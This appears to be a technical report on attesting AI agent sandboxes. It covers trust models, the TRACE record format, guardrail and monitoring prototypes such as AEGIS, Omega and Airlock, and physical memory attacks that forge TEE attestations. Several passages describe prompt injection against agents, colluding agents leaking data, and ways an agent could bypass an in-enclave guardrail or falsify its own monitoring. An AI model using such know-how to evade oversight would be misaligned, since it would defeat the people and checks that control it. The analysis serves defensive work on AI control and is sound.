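They don't rank the types, because the right choice depends on whom the relying party wants to guard against. A vendor that already trusts its cloud company loses little by accepting the company's token. The hospital didn't choose that cloud company and has more reason to avoid depending on it.

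Each relying party then takes a "provider trust stance". A Provider-Inclusive party accepts all three types, and a Provider-Independent party accepts only Type A. A Provider-Limited party chooses what to accept, such as Type A plus one named service for one component. In the draft, end users are expected to be Provider-Independent by default.

For example, the AMD vendor might move its model onto a GPU in the same machine as its sandbox. The vendor's key store, which releases encryption keys to the machine, is Provider-Inclusive, while the hospital is Provider-Independent.

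| Evidence from the machine | Type | Vendor's key store | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's signed report | A | Accepts | Accepts |
| Cloud company's token confirming the report | B | Accepts | Disregards |
| Token for the GPU from NVIDIA's service | C | Accepts | Rejects |

The key store releases its keys, and the hospital may still trust the sandbox, but the hospital has no acceptable evidence about the GPU. It could ask for the GPU's own report and check the certificates back to NVIDIA, which would be Type A evidence, or it could become Provider-Limited and make an exception for NVIDIA's service. The hospital can make this choice only if the attestation discloses the type of each trust anchor, which the draft requires.

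The draft is less clear about what counts as the verdict. Spina and colleagues say in one place that each machine has a single, authoritative verdict, and in another that the same evidence can produce different verdicts for different consumers. A standard could avoid this conflict by having the verifier judge the machine's state and letting each relying party decide separately whether the evidence came by a route it accepts.

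### What a TRACE record contains

*TRACE* (Trust Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is the most direct attempt so far at a common record for agents. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* reports that AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute developed it with OPAQUE, which has since contributed it to the Linux Foundation. Version 0.1 is a developer preview from June 2026, and incompatible changes may follow before version 1.0. The project lists version 0.2 as planned, and no version after 0.1 appears to have come out.

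The project's example describes an agent that processes payments. Much of it comes from existing standards.

| Field | Content in the example | Standard | What a relying party still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `eat_profile`, `iat` | Format version and time of issue | EAT | Proof of freshness, since the example has no nonce |
| `subject` | The agent's name | SPIFFE | Proof that the caller owns the name |
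| `model` | Provider, model, version and hash of the weights | AI component inventories | Evidence from wherever the model runs |
| `runtime` | Processor type, launch hash and a web link | None named | The approved launch hash |
| `policy` | Hash, version and the mode "enforce" | None named | The policy |
| `data_class` | The label "confidential" | None named | A definition of the label |
| `tool_transcript` | Hash of the transcript and a count of three calls | MCP, A2A | The transcript |
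| `build_provenance` | Build system, hash and security level | SLSA | A link between the build and the launch hash |
| `appraisal` | The status "affirming", the verifier and its policy | EAR | The verifier's own signature |
| `transparency` | Link to an entry in a public log | SCITT | A check that the entry matches |
| `cnf` | A public key | None named | Proof that the caller holds the private key |

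SLSA is a standard for recording how someone built a piece of software, and SCITT is an IETF effort on append-only public logs. Version 0.1 supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100 GPU, so both of the hospital's vendors could produce records. It also lists a platform called `opaque`, which users have to ask the maintainers about. The hospital should refuse that value until it finds out what the platform is. Support for other GPUs is planned for version 0.2.

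The `runtime` field shows how a common envelope can hide missing reference values. The link in the example goes to AMD's service for the chip's signing key, which helps to check the signature, but AMD can't know what the vendor's software should hash to. Similarly, the hospital's sandboxes can't measure the weights of a model on another company's servers, so a hash in the `model` field would only be a value that somebody gave the vendor.

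### Hashes of an unpublished policy or transcript

The `policy` field contains a hash, and the project's example doesn't include the policy itself. Even if the vendor keeps the policy secret, readers can tell that two records with the same hash had the same policy, and an auditor who later receives the policy can confirm that nobody has altered it.

But the hospital can't tell whether the policy blocks the internet or allows everything. The mode "enforce" doesn't help, because strict enforcement of an empty set of rules permits every request. And a hash of rules is of little use without evidence that an intact program is applying them.

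The vendor could solve most of this by including the rules themselves, as in the earlier claims for the discharge-summary agent. If it considers them sensitive, it could show them privately to the hospital, or to an assessor who signs a statement that the rules with this hash meet the hospital's limits. The hospital would have to trust the assessor but would no longer depend on the vendor's description.

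A transcript hash has the same limits and some others. Like Sokolov's action records, it covers only what the agent did, so a transcript of three harmless calls could come from a sandbox that allows anything.

The transcript may also be incomplete. TRACE's reference software applies policy when an agent calls a tool. If the tool is a command line, the transcript might record a single call to run a script but not the forty network connections the script then opened. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes TRACE as a "tamper-proof receipt". That is roughly fair for changes made after signing, but if the software left out a call before signing, the receipt would still be valid.

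Even complete transcripts from two vendors can't be compared unless both vendors record events in the same way. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events. If both vendors used this format and shared their transcripts, the hospital could run one search over all of them.

TRACE would therefore work better for an audit than for deciding whether to admit an agent. It has no field for the network rules, the writable files or the readable credentials, although its policy could contain all of them. If it required a fresh nonce and the policy's contents in a common form, it could serve both purposes.

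The project's documentation also needs correcting. The issue time in the example works out to 23 June 2025, but the log entry is dated 23 June 2026. The list of standards cites EAR under AR4SI's document name. These are small errors in a preview, but they matter because developers copy examples.

### Names, tool calls and sandbox controls

Several other standards solve problems related to attestation. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each running program a name and a credential that other programs can check. The hospital could use it to distinguish the discharge-summary agent from the appointments agent without inventing a naming scheme for each vendor. SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, checks a program before issuing a credential, but it uses information about the platform and how the program was scheduled, which Spina and colleagues don't accept as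 a substitute for hardware evidence. They suggest combining the two, so that a program receives and renews its credential only while its machine passes attestation.

WIMSE (Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment) is the IETF's work on similar credentials. *Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials* (Novak, 2026) describes how these could help services that can't read attestation results. The hospital might have an old laboratory system that accepts only certificates. The sandbox would send its evidence to a credential broker, which would have a verifier check it. If the result was satisfactory, the broker would issue an ordinary certificate that the laboratory system could accept without any changes.

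This could greatly speed up adoption, but the laboratory system would receive only a valid certificate. It couldn't apply stricter network rules than the broker, and it wouldn't detect changes to the sandbox while the certificate was still valid. Novak gives the example of a program that moves from Germany to France and keeps a credential that places it in Germany. The draft is at an early stage, and its abstract still opens with the note "To be written last".

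Agent protocols give vendors common message formats. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how agents call tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how they exchange messages and tasks with each other. If both vendors use MCP, the hospital can compare their agents' tool calls more easily. But a correctly formed MCP request doesn't show that an agent is sandboxed, because an agent without a sandbox can send one too.

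OpenSandbox, an Agentic AI Foundation project, provides common controls for the sandbox itself. The foundation's announcement that the project had joined, *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (October 2026), describes one set of commands that creates, pauses, resumes, copies and deletes a sandbox, and another that runs code and handles files inside it. The same commands work whether the sandbox runs on Docker or Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many machines).

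A standard could build on this by adding a command that requests attestation evidence and by requiring new evidence after every resume or copy. OpenSandbox aims to make the underlying systems interchangeable for the agent, but the choice of system still matters to the hospital because two sandboxes that respond to the same commands may differ greatly in how hard they are to escape.

The announcement doesn't mention attestation. Its "measurements" are readings of processor and memory use, not hashes. The program that collects them runs inside the sandbox, where an agent that gained enough control could falsify them.

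### Conformance tests

A standard would need tests to show that different products reach the same answer. The following would cover the gaps described above.

| Test | Required outcome |
|---|---|
| Send old evidence with an outdated nonce | The verifier rejects it |
| Use the same sandbox settings on AMD and Intel | The sandbox claims are identical |
| Add one website to the network rules on each platform | Both results report the same wider access |
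| Present firmware below the agreed minimum | Every verifier assigns the same tier |
| Remove `executables` from an "affirming" result | The relying party refuses it |
| Report an open network to software that doesn't know the sandbox claims | The lower status makes the software refuse |
| Pair a processor's report with a GPU report from another machine | The verifier rejects the pair |
| Send Type C evidence to a Provider-Independent party | The party refuses it |
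| Try to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox | The connection fails |

Most of these tests can use stored evidence files, so anyone could easily rerun the tests after each software update. The files must include evidence that ought to fail, because valid evidence alone would never have exposed the Veraison scheme that didn't compare nonces.

Independent teams should also write the products under test, because libraries from one project can share the same misreading of the standard. The standard's examples should go through the same tests. In one EAR example, the explanation lists a configuration warning that the message doesn't contain, and an automatic check would have caught the mismatch.

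The connection test needs a running sandbox and is the only test in the table that compares the claims with what the sandbox does. It should try several routes, including looking up an outside name through DNS and using any service that the sandbox shares with others. Docker's test suites for its permission format could be a starting point. Since a vendor could submit a stricter sandbox for certification than the one it sells, the hospital should repeat the connection test on the live system.

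## What working prototypes have shown

Several research teams have built systems that attest some part of an AI agent and have measured the overhead. Signing and checking the evidence usually takes a fraction of a second. However, the prototypes with the strongest isolation have had the least realistic tests, and each prototype proves something different about the agent.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

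A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's messages or tool calls against safety rules. A company can advertise a guardrail without ever switching it on. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that would expose this, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*.

The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a public wrapper program, and a TEE measures the wrapper when it starts. The developer then loads the agent itself, which can stay secret. For each reply, the TEE signs a document containing the wrapper's measurement and

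commitment = hash(user's message, agent's reply)

The user computes the expected measurement from the public code, hashes the conversation and compares both values with those in the document. If they match and the signature is valid, the published guardrail program handled that message and reply.

The prototype ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on its owner's behalf, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The agent's model was GPT-5.1, reached over the internet. The prototype's two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text safe or unsafe, and Loki, which searches the web to check an answer's factual claims. Llama Guard 3 was tested on the ToxicChat dataset, and Loki on questions from FacTool-KBQA.

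| Step | With the TEE | Without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Reply to a ToxicChat message | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Reply to a FacTool-KBQA question | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Producing the signed document added about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. Most of the delay came from the encryption and network proxies that the enclave needs. The percentages are rough because reply times varied a lot between messages.

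The enclave machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times the $0.0104 for the ordinary machine that Jin and colleagues used for comparison. The ratio is so large mainly because the ordinary machine is tiny, while an enclave has to hold the whole guardrail program in memory. The difference is roughly $130 a month, which would matter to a hobbyist running a free chatbot but very little to a hospital.

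The team also tested tampering by changing a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the agent's reply in another 100. The checks caught every change. Hashes and signatures are supposed to detect such changes, so the trials mainly show that the team connected them correctly.

Jin and colleagues explicitly warn against reading or advertising the proof as a proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it labelled unsafe were safe. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also practise getting past it. Their example is a financial news agent that gives false advice and still presents a valid proof.

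A more serious weakness for sandboxing is that the agent runs in the same enclave as the guardrail, and nothing measures the agent. If it can run arbitrary commands there, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers supply only prompts, not executable code. That would help, but a developer could still prompt the agent to misuse a command-line tool, so the wrapper would have to restrict the tools as well.

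Llama Guard also ran outside the enclave, on a commercial service, so the proof covers the code that called the service but not the model that produced the response. Users have to decide for themselves whether to trust such services. They also have to trust Amazon, which runs the machines and signs the evidence.

### Checking an agent's actions against its job

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a design for supercomputers that attests the agent's actions. Even a perfect guardrail on messages wouldn't show a hospital which files the agent opened. The threat AEGIS is designed for is an agent that has valid credentials but follows instructions an attacker has hidden in its data.

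AEGIS works in four steps:

1. Each job gets a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, along with limits on data volume and running time.
2. An eBPF program in the kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to the network, sends data or starts programs.
3. Once a second, a collector on the machine signs a bundle of these records and sends it to a central verifier.
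4. The verifier compares the records with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

The verifier also compares agents with each other. If one agent writes to a shared file and another soon reads it, the verifier raises an alert, because two hijacked agents could be passing data this way.

Li and colleagues ran the full AEGIS system on one AMD machine with 256 cores. They staged four attacks: instructions planted in a shared file, instructions left by another user's job on the same machine, a compromised tool, and two agents cooperating to leak data. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second.

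That figure mostly reflects the one-second interval, because the team started each attack halfway between two reports. An attack that began just after a report would have nearly a full second before detection. The staged attacks sent 50 to 519 bytes before they were detected, but a faster attacker could send far more. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry about 60 megabytes in half a second.

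| Reporting interval | Median detection time | Processor time used by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.44% |
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.04% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.004% |

The verifier adds little overhead, but recording also slows programs down. It slowed a program that only opened files by 24% and one that only read files by 28%. Real programs also do other work, so recording slows them less. In a controlled study, the overhead was 0.3% for jobs that mostly compute and 3.9% for jobs that mostly move data. The team describes these results as showing trends, not the overhead to expect in deployment.

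The security results are also narrow. In the controlled tests, AEGIS caught all four attacks only when an optional list of known attack patterns, off by default, was turned on. Without the list, it missed the compromised tool. Removing any one of three other checks also let exactly one attack through, so each check seems to have been designed for a particular attack. Nobody has tested AEGIS against attacks that Li and colleagues didn't design.

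AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions across six workflows. Those actions weren't a random sample of ordinary work, and even if they had been, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

The main limitation Li and colleagues acknowledge is that AEGIS depends on the quality of the profile. The hospital's agent could still send its model provider more patient details than it needs to, up to the profile's volume limit.

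AEGIS also doesn't use a TEE. Software on the machine signs the evidence, and Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, the collector and the job scheduler are trustworthy. The computing centre runs the collector and the verifier, so AEGIS can inform the centre's own security staff. An outsider who received its reports would still have to trust the centre, and removing that need for trust is the hardest part of sandbox attestation.

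### Several agents in one confidential machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system designed for AMD SEV-SNP processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Its lower layer, the Trusted Agent Platform, starts from hardware. Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine is slow and wasteful. In the paper's measurements, one machine took about 18 seconds to start. So Omega puts many agents in one machine and separates them with AMD's privilege levels. A small monitor runs at level 0, the platform and its policy checks at level 1, and the agents and model at level 2.

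Omega's agents have no network access of their own. Omega checks every tool call and every message to another agent against a policy, much as TRACE's reference software does for tool calls. Its evidence can cover the platform, the GPU, the model, the agent's code, the policies, the user's request and the result. This is a considerable improvement on the hospital's evidence, which leaves out model inference.

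Attesting all of it each time would be slow, so Omega measures the parts that rarely change once and reuses the values.

| Part | Time to attest |
|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Request and result | About 0.2 seconds |

Attestation therefore adds about 25 seconds to the first request and about a fifth of a second to later ones. Later requests are faster because they reuse earlier measurements, which may be out of date.

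Bodea and colleagues tested speed using a small Llama model and WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites. Each turn took 5% to 20% less time than with a separate confidential machine per agent. It took 36% more time on average than with ordinary containers, which give no protection against the cloud company. These figures exclude the time spent calculating measurements. A new agent started in about a tenth of a second.

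To test security, the team adapted a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. Without a policy, hidden instructions produced a harmful tool call in 90% to 100% of attempts, depending on the attack. With a policy, no attack succeeded, although blocking one type depended on a person refusing to approve the call. The team created the attacks, the imitation tools and the policies, so the result shows that suitable rules can block known attacks, but not that a customer would write such rules in advance.

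Blocking an attack did not ensure that the model made the correct tool call. The strongest model tested made the correct call 99% of the time in normal use, 71% when an attacker had planted instructions, and 81% when the policy was blocking the attack. The weakest model made the correct call only 27% of the time with the policy on.

The biggest limitation is that the prototype Bodea and colleagues measured didn't include the privilege levels, which keep an agent away from the policy checks, or the measured boot, which records the platform's software so that an outsider can verify the platform. The team measured how long a switch between privilege levels takes and estimated that the switches would slow a task by 0.03% at most. That estimate may well be right, but it isn't evidence that the privilege levels would keep an agent away from the checks.

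They also used Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif, to prove that a valid attestation can come only from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works and that Omega's connection to its software registry is secure.

### A supervisor in its own protected machine

The hospital design put the network gateway in a separate TEE, out of the agent's reach. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) have built a very similar system, described in *Airlock*. The agent runs in one confidential virtual machine and its supervisor in another. The supervisor handles all of the agent's files and network connections, and holds the real passwords while the agent gets fake ones.

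Airlock also provides a way to show that the sandbox has no other route out, a problem the hospital design left open. Trusted firmware lets the agent's machine share memory only with the supervisor's machine, not with the host. The attestation covers this restriction as well as the software on both sides, and neither the agent nor the host can change the restriction later. The hospital would no longer have to trust the host's network settings.

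The supervisor sends its log to an outside ledger run on Microsoft's cloud, and a new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has stored a record of it. An attacker who later took over the supervisor could hide at most the last few seconds of file activity, unencrypted web requests and name lookups before the takeover, but any records made afterwards could not be trusted.

Moving data between the two machines adds overhead. File operations and short network messages lost less than 15% of their speed, but network throughput fell by 51% to 70% compared with a supervisor in the same machine. Abdollahi and colleagues think the slowdown matters little for typical agent tasks. That is plausible for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model, but less so for one that downloads large packages or datasets.

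Airlock uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which no commercial processor supported at the time of the work. So the team checked that the system functioned in an emulator and measured its speed on a small development board that imitates the protected area in software. The board has no hardware to enforce the separation, so its results can only approximate the system's speed.

Airlock also needs changes to Arm's firmware, and Abdollahi and colleagues say that a version for AMD or Intel processors would need those companies' cooperation. Both of the hospital's vendors use AMD or Intel processors, so a standard that required this kind of isolation today would exclude them.

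Some leaks would remain even on real hardware. An agent working with a hostile host could encode data in how or when it accesses its virtual devices. The design also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a service the policy lets it contact.

### What each result proves

| System | What a valid result proves | Source of the evidence | What the hospital would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A safeguard ran: the published guardrail program handled this message and reply | Amazon's Nitro platform | The guardrail's accuracy, outside model services and Amazon |
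| Omega | Certain code ran: this platform, model, agent and policy produced this result | AMD's processor, NVIDIA's GPU and Omega's own software | The policy, and that the measured software has no serious flaws |
| Airlock | Certain code ran, and the supervisor controls the agent's network and file access | Arm's protected firmware | The policy, and that the supervisor has no serious flaws |
| AEGIS | Behaviour stayed within a rule, for the actions it records | Software on the same machine as the agent | The profile, the kernel and the computing centre |

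Before issuing a credential, the hospital would learn most from evidence like Airlock's, because it concerns what the agent can reach. AEGIS becomes useful once the agent is working. The two could be combined. Airlock's supervisor runs outside the agent's kernel and already monitors every file request and connection, so it could apply rules like those in AEGIS without relying on that kernel. It would not detect programs starting inside the agent's machine, and a central verifier would still have to compare different agents. Nobody appears to have built this combination.

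In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of the wider field, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) similarly found that some of the hardware is mature enough for limited use, but that no established framework yet combines the pieces to protect a complete agent system. Kogias and Haddadi also worked on Airlock, so they have some stake in this conclusion.

### Fleets, hostile operators and second implementations

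The measurements come from a rented cloud machine, two servers and a development board, while the results for larger numbers of agents come from simulations. Bodea and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on 64 machines, using records of real demand for language models, and found that Omega kept delays close to those of ordinary containers. Li and colleagues estimated an overhead of 4% with 500 agents. Neither simulation included many of the difficulties of running a fleet, such as software updates that change the reference values, machines with different firmware, or a verifier that goes offline.

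Even a low error rate also produces many false alarms across a large fleet. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 50 actions a day and AEGIS wrongly flags one action in a thousand. That would be 50 false alarms a day, which would probably lead staff to loosen the rules. A test with 42 actions is too small to distinguish this error rate from zero.

None of these experiments put a determined, hostile operator in charge of the real machine. The tampering trials for Proof-of-Guardrail covered an operator who edits files and relies on nobody checking. AEGIS assumes an honest operator. Omega and Airlock are meant to withstand a hostile one, but the tests of Omega left out its main internal barrier, and the tests of Airlock ran without real protective hardware. Both designs also leave physical attacks on the processor out of scope, though an operator with access to the machine is well placed to attempt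 them.

Each team also wrote its own evidence format and its own rules for judging evidence, so a verifier built for one system couldn't read another's results. A second team could write a verifier for Proof-of-Guardrail fairly easily, because Jin and colleagues have released their code. That team would have to rebuild the wrapper from the public source and get exactly the same measurement, as must any user who doesn't want to trust the developer's published hash.

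## Physical attacks on the hardware that signs attestations

Omega and Airlock both depend on hardware that keeps its signing key secret. In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on such hardware, each requiring at most about $1,000 of equipment. A fourth followed in September 2026. Someone with a suitable server and some skill can now make it produce false attestations, so the hospital has to consider who has physical possession of the machine as well as what it signed.

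### Four attacks on server memory

All four attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. A passive interposer only records the traffic, while an active one alters it.

Two of the attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of server memory. WireTap, developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted cryptographic keys from memory traffic (Underhill, 2025, *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*). It targeted SGX, Intel's older TEE, which protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. Battering RAM, developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a module that KU Leuven says cost under 50 euros. It affected AMD's SEV-SNP as well as SGX, and according to Keysight (2025) it could forge AMD attestations.

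The WireTap team then attacked DDR5, the memory in current servers, in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The newest attack, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), comes from the KU Leuven group and several partners, who describe an active interposer for DDR5 and have released its designs.

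| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | September 2025 | Autumn 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Affected hardware | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |
| Type | Passive | Active | Passive | Active |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
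| Physical access | Under 45 minutes | Limited access to the motherboard | About 15 minutes | One brief visit |
| Data | Keys only | Protected SGX memory | Keys from programs in protected memory | Memory of a TDX virtual machine |
| Attestation signing key | Yes, Intel's | Possible on Intel | Yes, Intel's | Not needed |
| Forged attestations | SGX | SEV-SNP | SGX and TDX | TDX |

The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives only three minutes for TEE.fail, and notes that the attacker must also have compromised the server's kernel. DDRop also requires control of the server's software. Gaining that control is an obstacle for a visiting technician, but the server's owner already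 has it.

AMD fared somewhat better in TEE.fail, which didn't extract AMD's attestation key but did extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a protected virtual machine. The hospital's gateway might keep its connection's private key in such a machine, and an attacker who copied that key would defeat the check against relay attacks. DDRop's effect on AMD is also more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

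### Why encrypted memory leaks

These processors encrypt memory deterministically. For a given key, the encrypted form depends only on the data and its address:

encrypted value = encrypt(key, address, data)

The encryption formula has no input that changes between writes, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. An observer can't read the data but can see when a value repeats. If a program handles predictable values, the observer can gradually build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their contents. Signing programs often look up entries in a small table, and the secret key determines which entries they use, so an observer who recognises the entries can work out the key.

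Intel's earlier SGX design, on consumer processors, was stronger because its memory encryption used a value that changed with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, however, it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel dropped the changing value in the server version to support up to a terabyte.

DDRop exploits a different gap, the lack of freshness checks. The processor can't tell whether the data it reads is current, because old data still decrypts correctly. The interposer drops selected writes, so the processor keeps using old contents that the attacker prepared.

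### What a stolen key can sign

TEE.fail extracted the key that an Intel machine uses to certify its attestation keys. With it, Chuang and colleagues could certify their own keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. The Ritual engineer notes that one forged report verified at Intel's highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

Suppose the appointments vendor, which uses Intel processors, had such a key. It could run its agent on an ordinary machine with no sandbox and sign a report containing the approved launch hash, the hospital's fresh nonce and the hash of the key for its own connection. Every check described so far would pass. The claims about network rules and readable credentials would also be worthless, because they depend on the measured software running.

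However, Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to one chip, so each false statement the forger makes still carries that chip's identity. Several of the defences below rely on this.

The attack also affected GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented NVIDIA attestation evidence from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection. The team didn't need NVIDIA's signing key because the evidence was genuine, though it described another GPU. MITRE's proposed link between the two nonces might not have stopped this, because someone who can sign any processor report can also work out the matching GPU nonce and get evidence for it from an uncompromised GPU elsewhere.

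DDRop can produce a false report without stealing a key. De Meulemeester and colleagues started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate one. A genuine Intel processor then signed the false value. A dishonest vendor would want to do nearly the same thing. Intel's stricter memory setting, cryptographic integrity, blocks DDRop's attacks on other people's virtual machines but not this forgery.

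An agent couldn't carry out any of these four attacks from inside its sandbox, because somebody has to install the board. The threat comes from people with physical access to the server.

### The manufacturers' position

Intel says its memory encryption isn't meant to protect against interposers, and cites a 2021 publication that stated this limit. It didn't plan to issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept the same position and listed 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the processors concerned. For the same reason, AMD announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Arm also excludes physical attacks, according to The Hacker News (2025).

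The manufacturers have been open about this limit, but the technology is meant to protect data from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. Intel advises relying parties to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. Whether that is enough depends on who is checking the attestation and who holds the hardware.

### A customer checking a large cloud provider

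The exclusion is fairly reasonable here. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to get equipment in, install it on the right live server and get the results out, probably with help from several people.

The cloud company also has little reason to help a vendor deceive a hospital. If the hospital is mainly worried that the vendor has removed the sandbox, an independent data centre is a useful barrier between the vendor and the hardware.

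Some risk remains from rogue technicians, tampering with memory modules during delivery, and access compelled by a government, all of which De Meulemeester and colleagues list. The Ritual engineer worries that secret legal orders could make both a cloud company and a chipmaker cooperate, but admits that the part about chipmakers' keys is speculation. A hospital may accept these risks, but it would then still be trusting the cloud company.

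It also has to know that the machine is in that company's data centre. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the engineer explains that anyone could run it on their own TDX server. The attestation would look the same as one from Google's cloud, because Google did not sign ordinary TDX evidence. A vendor could therefore claim to use Google while running the agent on a server in its own office.

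### A regulator checking an operator that owns the machines

A regulator might want to know whether an AI developer runs its agents in approved sandboxes in its own data centre. The developer has the servers, controls their software, can take as long as it likes and can easily afford to spend a thousand dollars on an attack. The manufacturers' exclusion covers the party that the regulator is checking, so a valid attestation is weak evidence against a developer determined to cheat.

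Blockchain networks are the closest real example, because strangers run the machines and the other members rely on attestation. The WireTap team used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret, a network for private transactions, and received the secret seed that its members share. Chuang and colleagues later showed that they could obtain Secret's master key by extracting a private key from one member's TEE, without forging an attestation. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, which is only mildly reassuring because a good forgery looks like an ordinary attestation.

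Attestation would still help the regulator. It could reveal honest mistakes, like the open network in Anthropic's exercises, and a developer that wanted to lie would have to commit fraud by tampering with hardware.

For more assurance, the regulator would need to control physical access to the servers. Annual inspections wouldn't be enough, because someone could copy a key and remove the interposer before the inspectors arrive. DDRop's board is also small and runs at full memory speed, while earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down. It might work better to reset each machine's keys in front of an inspector, record the chip's identity and then seal the server. Nobody appears to have tested this on agent sandboxes.

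### Restricting who may join and proving who runs a machine

The proposed replies are at very different stages.

| Reply | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Restricting who may join | In use on several blockchain networks |
| Proving who runs a machine | In use at Microsoft and Amazon; tools for other owners are new or experimental |
| Revoking keys | Available, once somebody knows about the theft |
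| Updating firmware | In use against software flaws; no fix for interposers |
| Requiring several trust anchors | In limited use |
| Redesigning memory encryption | Not available on current servers |

The quickest response was for networks to stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted members, as the WireTap researchers recommended. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response either had such controls already or added them. The hospital could similarly accept only chips on a list, which would exclude a key stolen from any other chip, but someone would have to know who controls the listed chips.

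Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a simple way to show this. The organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for its chip's unique identifier, and the verifier makes one extra comparison:

chip identifier in the evidence = chip identifier in the organisation's certificate

A vendor using a key stolen from its own server would fail the extra check, because Intel's certificate links that key to the wrong chip. In tests, the check took about 5 milliseconds. The prototype handles evidence from Intel, AMD and Arm, though the Arm evidence came from an emulator.

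The certificate proves only who registered the chip, so the hospital has to infer who controls it now. If the organisation sells the server and forgets to revoke the certificate, the new owner inherits it. The design also assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's machines. It would therefore help a hospital that receives a certificate from a large cloud company, but not a regulator that receives one from the developer it is checking.

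Comparable schemes already exist. AMD issues special signing keys to registered cloud companies. Microsoft's Azure adds its own certificate chain to the hardware evidence, and Amazon signs Nitro attestations itself. Google was reportedly working on something similar for TDX when the Ritual engineer was writing. Its separate Confidential Space service already issued Google-signed tokens for containers.

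Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, lets any owner sign for its machines. The engineer said the tools were not yet available, but Sakurai reported in September that Intel now ships them with its attestation software. They cover only Intel's TEEs.

Two other schemes try to depend less on the owner's word. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) links a virtual machine to a TPM that the cloud company has certified. This takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds and gives attackers a new opportunity to exploit flaws in TPMs. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. When the engineer wrote, only the first level of the Alliance's scheme was running, and it relied on human witnesses to check each machine. Such checks won't scale easily to a large cloud, but the Alliance's scheme is the only one of these that might suit the regulator,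 since the witnesses needn't work for the operator.

### Recovering from a stolen key

A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key only after somebody notices the theft. TEE.fail worked on machines that Intel's checks rated fully up to date, and nothing in a forged report shows that the key has been copied. Sakurai points out that the organisation running a machine can revoke its own certificate faster than the manufacturer can act. This works only if verifiers check the revocation list, and that check was optional in Sakurai's prototype.

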